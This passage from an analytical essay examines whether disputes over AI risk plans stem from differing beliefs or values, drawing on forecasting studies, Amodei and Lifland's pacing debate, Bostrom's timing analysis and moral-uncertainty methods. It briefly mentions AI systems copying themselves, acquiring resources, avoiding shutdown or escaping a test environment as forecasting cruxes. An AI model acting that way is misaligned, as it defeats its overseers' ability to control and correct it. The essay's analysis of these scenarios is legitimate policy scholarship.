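| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Nearly all the rest were definitional, so speakers clashed over values less often than the number of value premises would suggest. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence for long, are a typical pair. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures.

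Arguments about AI companions look different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her evidence, but he thought real human contact was preferable, so better data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. About a third of the disagreements in the companionship debate were about values. This was more than the premises would predict, but the sample was small and the excess was not statistically significant. Still, the contrast suggests that the method can find a dispute about values when speakers express one.

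### Two months of argument among forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for it in 2023. Eleven were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and nine of these were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were recommended by a funder of AI safety work or by people close to it.

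For eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise the other person's view. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants forecast the most promising ones. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Before | After |
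|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the growing response to AI from governments and the public. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. So it is not unusual for careful opponents to still disagree at the end of a project.

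The participants understood one another's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Their expectations for the next few years explain little of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that change would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if the testers did not find these abilities.

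Longer-range forecasts explain more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would kill at least half of humanity or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

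Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to deeper habits of thought. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants relied on such arguments more readily, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species extinct. These habits affect how people form beliefs rather than what they value, so this study also supports the importance of beliefs. The researchers later published their findings in *Risk Analysis*.

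### What the two studies leave out

Koçak and her co-authors paired optimists about AI risk with pessimists, and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people because their risk forecasts were far apart. So neither study would have compared two people who are equally afraid of AI but want different plans. Amodei, on one side, and Scher and colleagues, on the other, are roughly such a pair, since all of them take a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously.

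People with different forecasts don't always favour different plans. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. If both meant what they wrote, they might have backed the same plan as the concerned group despite disagreeing enormously with it about the odds.

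Speakers also leave many values unstated. In the podcasts, 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit, compared with about 9% of factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models filled in missing premises, and that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion even though its participants had months to state their values. The first reply is only partly convincing. A model can infer that a speaker thinks extinction is bad, but the transcript may contain nothing about whether the speaker would accept a 1% risk of it in return for curing cancer. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that extinction is unacceptable and still differ widely in how much risk of it they would accept. The second reply is weaker, because the participants were mainly trying to explain a difference in probabilities, which they could do without discussing how much risk they would accept.

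The podcast data offer slight evidence that values play a larger role. Four optimistic speakers argued that machines, being tougher than people, could carry life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died out. Two pessimistic speakers argued that machines would outlast fragile humans and inherit the future. Both groups made almost the same forecast, which the optimists found comforting and the pessimists found bleak. They seem to disagree much more about whether AI succession would be good than about what will happen.

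The adversarial collaboration also had trouble with succession. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI "displacing" humans included cases where people deliberately chose trustworthy AI successors, and some participants said they would not necessarily consider displacement bad. The gap between the two groups' dates, 2045 and 2450, is therefore weak evidence of when either group expects something terrible to happen.

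The share of disagreements that are about values can differ from the share of the gap between plans that values explain. Two people might disagree about nine facts and one value. If the value is that no government may ever restrict research, settling all nine facts might leave their plans as far apart as before. If the value concerns something minor, settling one fact might be enough to close the gap. The 11.1% figure is compatible with either case, so it doesn't show that values explain a ninth of the dispute over what to do about AI.

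### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, the AI Futures Project replied. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation, including the waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research. His two main disagreements with Amodei concern time and China.

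Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the United States can probably make the risk "very small" by slowing down on its own, though Amodei does not say so directly. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His group estimates from its modelling that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI capable of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That delay could be very useful if researchers were a year from solving alignment, but it would make little difference if they were ten years away.

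Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and governments to negotiate a slowdown afterward. Amodei rejects a pause and wants to keep chip controls in place during any safety talks with China.

Both men have said what would change their plans. Amodei would stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible. Lifland writes that if China refused any deal and insisted on racing, the United States should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". That would be a limited race, much closer to what Amodei already supports. If each man held the other's forecasts, he might largely adopt the other's plan. Their case is good evidence that a large gap between plans can come mainly from different beliefs.

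But the gap may not come entirely from beliefs. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of AI's benefits, and he might still reject one for that reason if he expected a deal with China to hold. Lifland wants "high confidence" that dangerous AI is safe before anyone builds it. Neither man gives a probability, so "very small" risk and "high confidence" could mean quite different cutoffs.

A harder case, in which alignment will take ten years and China will not make a deal, would reveal more about their values. Lifland would go ahead slowly. Amodei could not easily stop development and also keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and his choice would show how bad he thinks a Chinese victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

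### Bostrom and the case for a halt

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Suppose everyone puts the risk of launching now at 10% and expects safety research to cut it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's 2026 analysis, the simplest timing rule counts only years of life for people already alive, and it favours launching at once. Scher and colleagues would wait, for decades if necessary.

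The two sides may still hold different beliefs about other things, such as how long people would live after a successful launch. We can isolate the value question by keeping the same 10% risk and rate of progress but judging the choice by humanity's survival instead of the survival of people alive today. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, as in Binder's example, the recommended plan then changes from an immediate launch to a halt of about 22 years.

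Replacing Bostrom's death rate with the actual, lower one raises the recommended wait under his rule from zero to about five years. Correcting this one factual assumption closes roughly a quarter of the gap, and the other 17 years come from the difference in values.

This comparison shows that a difference in values alone can produce opposite plans. It doesn't show that this is why Bostrom disagrees with Scher and colleagues, because Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view and Scher and colleagues hardly rely on arguments about future generations. Two hand-picked pairs also can't show how common each kind of dispute is.

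### Swapping beliefs and swapping values

A small example shows why there is no single way to split the disagreement between beliefs and values. It compares three plans: diffusion, a race with limits, and a thirty-year halt after which people build superintelligence. Everyone in the example agrees that the limited race would halve the risk that diffusion brings, and that the halt would cut it by 90%. These figures and the weights below are illustrative. The two forecasts of the risk under diffusion, 0.12% and 20%, are taken from the final medians in the adversarial collaboration.

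Three people score the outcomes differently. Today's world scores 0, and success after diffusion scores 1.

| What the person puts first | Success after limited race | Success after halt | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.9 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Later generations | 0.99 | 0.97 | −10 |
| Liberty | 0.6 | 0.3 | −2 |

The first person gives a low score to success after a halt because many people would die waiting for it. The second sees almost no loss in waiting and thinks a catastrophe would be far worse. The third dislikes the restrictions in a halt and, to a lesser degree, the concentration of power in a race.

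Each plan's score is the same weighted sum as in the earlier examples. At a 20% risk under diffusion, the limited race has a 10% risk. For the person who puts people alive now first, it scores

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.61

The full results are:

| Risk under diffusion | What the person puts first | Diffusion | Limited race | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | People alive now | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
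| 0.12% | Later generations | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.12% | Liberty | **1.00** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20% | People alive now | 0.40 | **0.61** | 0.45 |
| 20% | Later generations | −1.20 | −0.11 | **0.75** |
| 20% | Liberty | **0.40** | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Giving each person the other forecast changes the favourite plan of two of the three, since the person who puts liberty first chooses diffusion either way. The effect of swapping values can be measured by comparing people who share a forecast, which gives three pairs at each forecast. All three people choose the same plan at 0.12% and three different plans at 20%, so the plan changes in three of the six pairs.

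The count depends heavily on which forecasts are in the test.

| Forecasts compared | Belief swaps that change the plan | Value swaps that change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 10% and 20% | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.12% and 95% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The people and plans are the same in both rows, but values seem to explain everything in the second row and nothing in the third. With these weights, all three people choose diffusion when the risk is below about 0.2% and a halt when it is above about 33%. Between those levels, at least two of them disagree. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% falls within that range. The near-certainty of doom in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is well above it, and the median sceptic's forecast is just below it.

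The range of values matters in the same way. If all three people cared mostly about later generations, swapping their values would change little. Similarly, if a gardener sows identical seeds in very different soils, the soil will explain nearly all the difference in the plants' heights, but only because the gardener chose seeds that don't vary.

The order of the swaps can also change the answer. Suppose one person prioritizes people alive now and expects a 0.12% risk, while another prioritizes later generations and expects 20%. The first person wants diffusion and the second wants a halt. If the first person adopts the second's forecast, they move to the limited race, and if they then adopt the second's values, they move to a halt, so each change seems to explain part of the gap. But if they adopt the values first, they still want diffusion until they also adopt the forecast, which then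 seems to explain the whole gap.

The choice also depends on how well people think a halt would work. Suppose the person who puts later generations first still expects a 20% risk but thinks the halt would break down early and cut the risk only to 15%. The halt's score falls from 0.75 to −0.68, and they switch to the limited race. This is one reason Lifland and Amodei's dispute about China matters so much.

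### When values shape beliefs

All of these tests treat beliefs and values as separate, but in people they affect each other. Someone who hates government surveillance has a motive to believe that AI is harmless, because a serious danger would strengthen the case for monitoring. Someone who thinks technology companies have too much power may find stories of disaster easier to believe. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason that so much discussion changed few minds.

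Beliefs can also shape values. A researcher who decides that nobody can stop AI from taking over may gradually come to see this as a good thing, as Kulveit suspects has happened to some people who welcome succession. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes now based on forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity and value as AI becomes more political. If that happened, evidence that would change people's minds today might not change them in a few years.

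People also choose whom to trust. The researchers asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. This trust is partly a belief about who is reliable, but it may also depend on friendships and shared values. If so, the same evidence could push the forecasts of two people with different values further apart.

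Some disagreements are hard to put in either category. Whether a long theoretical argument is a good enough reason to restrict a technology depends partly on how often such arguments turn out to be right, and partly on whether it would be worse to act on a false alarm or to ignore a real one. Koçak and colleagues classed some disputes like this as evaluative, but acknowledge that their scheme does not properly distinguish disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence.

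If two people disagree about a plan even when they assume the same beliefs, that can reveal a dispute about values. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that they share values, because their values may have shaped the forecasts that originally divided them, and they could disagree again as soon as they met new evidence.

### A study that would measure the split

A better study would start by asking people to choose among the same few plans, described in enough detail that everyone was judging the same thing. Researchers could recruit people who favour halting, racing or diffusing advanced AI, including some who wrote the plans, some officials and a random sample of the public.

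The researchers would then ask about beliefs and values separately. To report their beliefs, people would consider each plan and estimate the probability of outcomes such as extinction, a lasting dictatorship, a comfortable life under AI rule, and success after a given delay. Concrete descriptions would prevent people from hiding a value judgement in the word "catastrophe". To show their values, people would choose between gambles with stated odds. Some gambles should be unrelated to AI, such as trying an experimental way of deflecting an asteroid, so that people could not pick answers just to support their favourite plan.

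The most important step would be to give everyone the same complete set of forecasts and ask them to choose a plan again. If 600 of 1,000 pairs of participants wanted different plans at the start, and 240 still did when they used shared forecasts, 40% of the disagreement would have remained. The researchers would need to repeat this at several levels of risk, perhaps from 0.1% to 95%, because a result at one level could be badly misleading about another. They could also reverse the exercise by asking people to use their own forecasts to advise a client with specified values. Averaging the results from the two orders would keep the estimate from depending on whether forecasts or values were held fixed first.

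Many participants would struggle to accept the stated odds. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may still choose a halt when told to assume a 2% risk, and this would look like a difference in values. The researchers could ask people to explain their choices and check whether each person's stated probabilities and weights predicted the plan they chose. If those predictions often failed, the study would have missed something that people care about or believe.

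The researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or two to find out how values and beliefs influence each other. They could show a random half new evidence, such as a report on an AI system that escaped its test environment, and see whether people with different values drew different conclusions. They could also ask the value questions again after people's forecasts had changed. If people who became more worried about AI also became less willing to accept risks unrelated to it, the researchers could no longer treat their first measurement of values as fixed.

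## Choosing a plan when unsure which values are right

Even if researchers could measure people's values perfectly, no one would learn from the results which values to have. A legislator might lean towards putting liberty first but suspect that saving the lives of people alive today matters more, and she might have to vote on a treaty next week. Philosophers have proposed several methods for making such decisions, which can lead to different plans.

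### Following the most credible view

Suppose this legislator, Dana, is unsure which of the three people in the previous section's example has the right values. She accepts the example's forecasts that the risk of catastrophe is 20% under diffusion, 10% under a limited race and 2% under a halt. Her credence in each view is how likely she thinks it is to be right.

| What the view puts first | Dana's credence | Diffusion | Limited race | Halt |
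|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 40% | **0.40** | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| People alive now | 35% | 0.40 | **0.61** | 0.45 |
| Later generations | 25% | −1.20 | −0.11 | **0.75** |

The simplest method is to act on the view with the highest credence, which would lead Dana to choose diffusion. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how people divide up views. Dana might distinguish between treating liberty as one good among others and treating it as a constraint, and give each version 20%. The view that puts people alive now first would then have her highest credence, and she would switch to the limited race even though her opinion of the plans had not changed.

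She could avoid this by choosing the plan most likely to be best, which is diffusion, at 40%, however she divides the views. But this method ignores how much better or worse a plan is under each view. Diffusion is only 0.06 better than the limited race if liberty comes first, but 1.09 worse if later generations come first.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. Dana should multiply each plan's score on a view by her credence in that view, then add up the results:

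expected choiceworthiness(plan) = Σ credence(view) × score(plan on that view)

For the halt, this gives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.45. The limited race gets 0.32 and diffusion gets zero, so Dana should choose the halt.

This calculation assumes that a point means the same on every view. The scale sets today's world at 0 and success after diffusion at 1, so that success counts equally whichever view is right. Catastrophe is −10 for someone who puts later generations first and −2 for the others. Dana could just as well assume that catastrophe is equally bad on all three views and that the value of success differs. She would then multiply the scores in the first two rows by five, and the limited race would score highest.

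MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in arguments about eating meat. Someone who decides that animals matter as much as people might be raising the value of animals or lowering the value of people. Eating chicken is a grave risk in the first case and a minor one in the second. MacAskill and colleagues think both comparisons are legitimate and that people have to decide how plausible each one is.

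When there is no fact about how two views compare, they recommend giving the views equal influence by scaling their scores to have the same variance. For each view, Dana would subtract the average score from every plan's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In her table, the standard deviation is 0.80 for later generations and 0.06 for liberty, so the original scale gave later generations about 13 times as much influence per point of credence.

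| Method | Diffusion | Limited race | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the plan is best | **40%** | 35% | 25% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, success equally good on all views | 0.00 | 0.32 | **0.45** |
| Expected choiceworthiness, catastrophe equally bad on all views | 1.20 | **1.72** | 1.48 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variance | −0.20 | **0.56** | −0.37 |

Each of the three plans wins in at least one row, although Dana's beliefs and credences are the same in every row. Calling one scale neutral doesn't solve this problem. Even equal variance, which seems fair, gives a view on which the choice hardly matters as much weight as one on which it matters enormously, if Dana applies it only to these three plans.

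### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested another method in 2006, which Newberry and Ord have developed. Dana imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence, so liberty gets 40 out of 100. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each plan's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact the plan with the most votes wins, so Dana never has to carry out a plan that almost every delegate opposed.

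Without a deal, Dana's delegates would face a lottery with a 40% chance of diffusion, 35% of the limited race and 25% of the halt. The delegates for people alive now would prefer a guaranteed limited race, since it is their first choice. So would the delegates for later generations, because it would raise their expected score from −0.33 to −0.11. The liberty delegates would do slightly better with the lottery, with an expected score of 0.342 instead of 0.340. The others would therefore need to offer them only a small concession, such as an expiry date for the government's power to track chips. Dana's parliament would probably choose a limited race with that clause.

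Newberry and Ord consider this ability to find compromises a major advantage, because maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to favour options that are excellent on one view and poor on another. But a parliament can also be inconsistent. Suppose three views with equal credence rank the plans in these orders:

- diffusion, race, halt;
- race, halt, diffusion;
- halt, diffusion, race.

Two thirds of the delegates then prefer diffusion to the race, two thirds prefer the race to the halt, and two thirds prefer the halt to diffusion. If they voted on two plans at a time, the winner would depend on the order of the votes. Considering many decisions together reduces this problem and gives them more room to make deals, but makes it much harder to work out what they would agree to.

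Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view could be one group in such a parliament, and this is a sensible way to read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The delegates for people alive now can use his calculations to work out what to ask for, but the calculations don't settle the parliament's decision.

Those delegates care a lot about medical progress in the next few decades, while the delegates for later generations care mainly about the risk of extinction. The two groups could compromise by delaying superintelligence while doctors used narrow AI systems to treat disease and slow ageing. The compromise would fail if only superintelligence could produce those treatments, or if the medical systems were themselves a step towards it.

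### Dividing money and effort

A donor may be able to split their money among several plans. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the idea that each view should control a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. They say that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, seem to follow a rule like this. A donor with Dana's credences could spend 40% on protecting hospitals and power grids, 35% on alignment research at leading companies and 25% on promoting a halt.

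A government can't divide itself between plans as easily. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it, but partly blocking both washes debris into them and kills every animal. A country that joined a halt while secretly funding a race might similarly end up with both the surveillance of the halt and the danger of the race.

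In another example, a donor is torn between a view on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If the donor funds fertility treatment and contraception equally, the effects cancel out and the money achieves nothing on either view. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose letting representatives of the two views bargain, starting from what would happen if they failed to agree. Each representative scores spending all the money on their own favourite cause at 10, on the opposing cause at −10 and on malaria nets at 3. Without a deal, the two causes cancel out and both representatives score the result at zero, so they should agree to buy the nets.

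A donor who is paying lobbyists on both sides of an AI treaty could instead fund defences against engineered pandemics. This works well for donors, because they can usually find a third cause. It is less useful to a president who must either sign the treaty or refuse.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness has another problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A view that someone thinks is almost certainly wrong can determine what they should do, only because so much is at stake if it is right.

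Suppose Dana gives a one-in-a-million credence to the view that every possible future life counts as much as a living person's. Even weighted by that credence, the 10^23 people per century in Bostrom's supercluster would outweigh the living by more than ten million to one. She would have to choose whichever plan best protected them, whatever it did to anyone else. Someone could then ask her to give a similar credence to the view that AI successors would have vastly better experiences than humans. If even more were at stake on that view, she might have to hurry to build them. Her plan would depend on which of two tiny credences was larger, which nobody can measure.

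MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case in which Doug could save ten lives by lying. He is almost certain that he should, but gives a small credence to the view that lying is infinitely wrong. That small credence then outweighs any finite number of lives. They argue that giving such views no credence would be overconfident. But Doug should also give some credence to the view that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and with infinities on both sides the calculation has no answer.

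They reply that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause the same trouble when people are uncertain only about facts, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. This defends their method against the charge that the problem is unique to it, but it doesn't help Doug or Dana decide.

The other methods limit fanaticism to different degrees:

- **Following the most credible view** removes it, but also ignores a view with 30% credence that predicts a disaster.
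- **Equal variance** stops a view from gaining influence by raising its stakes. But MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for views that can't be compared, and Dana can compare two views that both count lives.
- **A parliament** gives a one-in-a-million view one delegate in a million, however high the stakes.
- **Bargaining** limits it in a similar way. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version, multiplying all of a view's scores by ten leaves the outcome unchanged.

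Equalising the gap between each view's best and worst options works much less well than equal variance, though the two methods sound similar. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, someone has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and otherwise believes in promoting wellbeing. On the wellbeing view, the worst possible outcome is ten billion people in agony. This method treats one lie as being as bad as that outcome, so she must not lie even to save her family from a murderer.

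Newberry and Ord accept that resisting fanaticism has a drawback. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any method of choosing must make people reckless about tiny chances of vast stakes, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent from one choice to the next. The drawback may be acceptable for plans about AI. People can support a halt without fanaticism if they think the risk of extinction is 10%, but probably not if they think it is one in a billion.

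### Does uncertainty favour delay?

One argument for delay is meant to avoid most of these difficulties. People can still build superintelligence later if they wait, but they can never correct the mistake if they build it and die out. By this reasoning, anyone unsure which values are right should wait until they know more.

The argument resembles an example in *Moral Uncertainty* about Julia, who is late for work and could speed round a blind corner. She should slow down even if she thinks the road is probably clear, because hitting someone would be far worse than arriving late. Some philosophers argue similarly that people should stop eating meat, because eating meat might be gravely wrong and eating vegetables can't be. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this overlooks other moral views, some of which imply that buying meat from well-treated animals is good because it causes more happy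 animals to exist.

Waiting to build superintelligence could do irreversible harm, because many people would die during a long delay. If superintelligence could have saved them and people alive now matter most, the delay would be a terrible mistake.

A better version of the argument relies on the chance to learn which values are correct. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that building now is worth +1 on the correct values and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Never building is worth 0. Building now has an expected value of 0.2. If a delay would reveal the correct values for certain, she could build only if it was right to, which has an expected value of 0.6. She should then wait if the delay itself would reduce that expected value by less than 0.4.

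But moral reflection is fallible. If it gave Dana the right answer 75% of the time, the most value she should give up to wait would fall to 0.15. At 60%, that amount would fall to zero, because no conclusion she reached would give her a reason to change her plan.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the head of a foundation with $10 million to spend. She gives 1% credence to a view on which improving conditions on factory farms would do far more good than preventing malaria. Learning the truth for certain would be worth 27% of her budget. Studying philosophical arguments would be worth 18.5% of it if they were 90% reliable, 2.9% if 75% reliable and nothing if 70% reliable.

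They do think moral inquiry deserves much more effort, because earlier generations committed atrocities such as slavery partly because of false moral views. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. A delay could therefore be very useful if people spent some of it thinking about these questions. If people spent all of it competing for an advantage after the delay, they might learn nothing about values, though the delay could still make AI safer.

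A delay could also close off choices. Governments might keep the surveillance powers they used to enforce it, or a rival that refused to wait might gain lasting dominance. If Dana's delay had a 10% chance of producing a permanent regime worth −1, the most value she should give up for 75% reliable reflection would drop from 0.15 to 0.015, before counting anyone who died during the delay.

Extinction is still harder to undo than a dictatorship, which people might later overthrow. That is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, but not to treat every delay as safe. Dana's uncertainty supports a verified delay with an expiry date much better than an indefinite one.

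### One person's doubts and a whole society's disagreement

Dana can use her credences to make her own decision, but a society has no credences of its own, and its members may each be certain of different things. If 40% of citizens put liberty first, that doesn't make the view 40% likely to be right. Each citizen also has a claim to a say in the decision, unlike the views Dana is weighing.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss who should choose the values of AI systems. If people knew which values were correct, they could justify a decision by showing that it followed from those values. Reasonable people disagree about values, so this justification is unavailable, and supporters of democracy hope to provide a political one instead by giving everyone affected a say.

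The case for this is strongest when people can't escape the decision. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It doesn't coerce a customer who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. By this standard, building superintelligence and enforcing a worldwide halt both need unusually strong justification, since nobody could opt out of either.

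Experts could reply that maximising expected choiceworthiness gives them a justification of their own, a possibility Steingrüber and Baum take seriously. But Dana's table suggests that two careful experts could use the method, agree on every fact and still recommend different plans because they used different scales to compare the views. It is hard to see why everyone else should accept one expert's choice of scale.

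### Votes, citizens' assemblies and treaties

A vote gives each adult an equal say but requires little effort from them. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people who hear from experts and debate for weeks or months. A treaty can bind several countries, but governments negotiate it, and many of them don't represent their people. These procedures could complement one another. An assembly could propose how much risk is acceptable, and voters could accept or reject its proposal. If they accepted it, governments could negotiate a treaty with that mandate.

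Supporters of a vote sometimes add that large groups make better decisions. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. The calculation also assumes that voters don't influence each other, which they do, and that there is a correct answer. Fairness is therefore a safer reason to hold a vote than accuracy.

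Procedures such as citizens' assemblies take time. Ireland's assembly on abortion and other issues first met in October 2016, and the abortion referendum followed in May 2018. Amodei fears that dangerous swarms of AI agents could arrive in 6 to 12 months. If companies kept developing AI during a process that slow, they might settle the question before anyone voted. If governments paused development first, they would impose part of a halt without the consent they were seeking. A pause that expired unless voters renewed it would limit this unfairness, but a dying person could still object.

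Future people can't vote either. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and an assembly could reserve seats for people with a similar role. To set the number of seats, the organisers would have to take a position on whose lives count before the assembly met. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view would give none to people who might never exist, while someone who counts every possible life equally would give them nearly all. The organisers would face similar choices about including foreigners and possibly conscious AI systems.

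Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a general problem for democratic approaches, since the rules of a fair procedure rest on values that some people reject. They also worry that people with very different values might agree only on principles too weak to control AI. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable. A mixture seems right for transition plans too, though superintelligence could make those safeguards very hard to maintain.

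### Features that several value systems could support

People who can't agree on values may still agree on parts of a plan. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term policy because of what superintelligence might make possible. Three features seem to appeal to people with quite different values.

| Feature | Who has reason to support it | Who would still object |
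|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as inspections of data centres | Nationalists who fear cheating, and people who want to protect everyone equally | People who want their country to dominate, and people who think inspectors would have unchecked power |
| Reversible steps, such as expiry dates and gradual releases of AI | People who fear tyranny, and people who fear extinction | People who think a halt might lapse too early, and sick people who can't wait for gradual releases |
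| Shared benefits, such as cheap medicines and payments from AI profits | Impartialists, people who give priority to the badly off, and governments without frontier AI | Nationalists who would lose an advantage, and people who oppose the taxes |

Suppose Dana considers combining these features in a fourth plan, a verified slowdown that is shorter than the halt, has an expiry date and allows free use of medical AI. Assume it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5%, and that success under it is worth 0.5 if liberty comes first, 0.75 if people alive now do, and 0.98 if later generations do. Its overall scores on the three views are then about 0.38, 0.61 and 0.43.

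This plan is at least slightly better than the limited race on every view. It has the highest expected choiceworthiness on all three scales in the earlier table. Every group in Dana's parliament would prefer it to the lottery, so the liberty delegates would need no further concession. Only the methods that follow the most credible view or pick the plan most likely to be best would still choose diffusion.

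But if the slowdown cut the risk only to 12%, it would be worse than the limited race on all three views. So Dana's best compromise depends on whether governments could verify the slowdown and use the time well.

Even if they could, some people would reject the compromise. Someone who thinks restricting research is always wrong would object to even a brief restriction. Someone who welcomes an AI takeover would see little reason to make one less likely. An old person who expected superintelligence to save them might prefer the faster, riskier plan, and would lose more from the compromise than almost anyone who voted for it.
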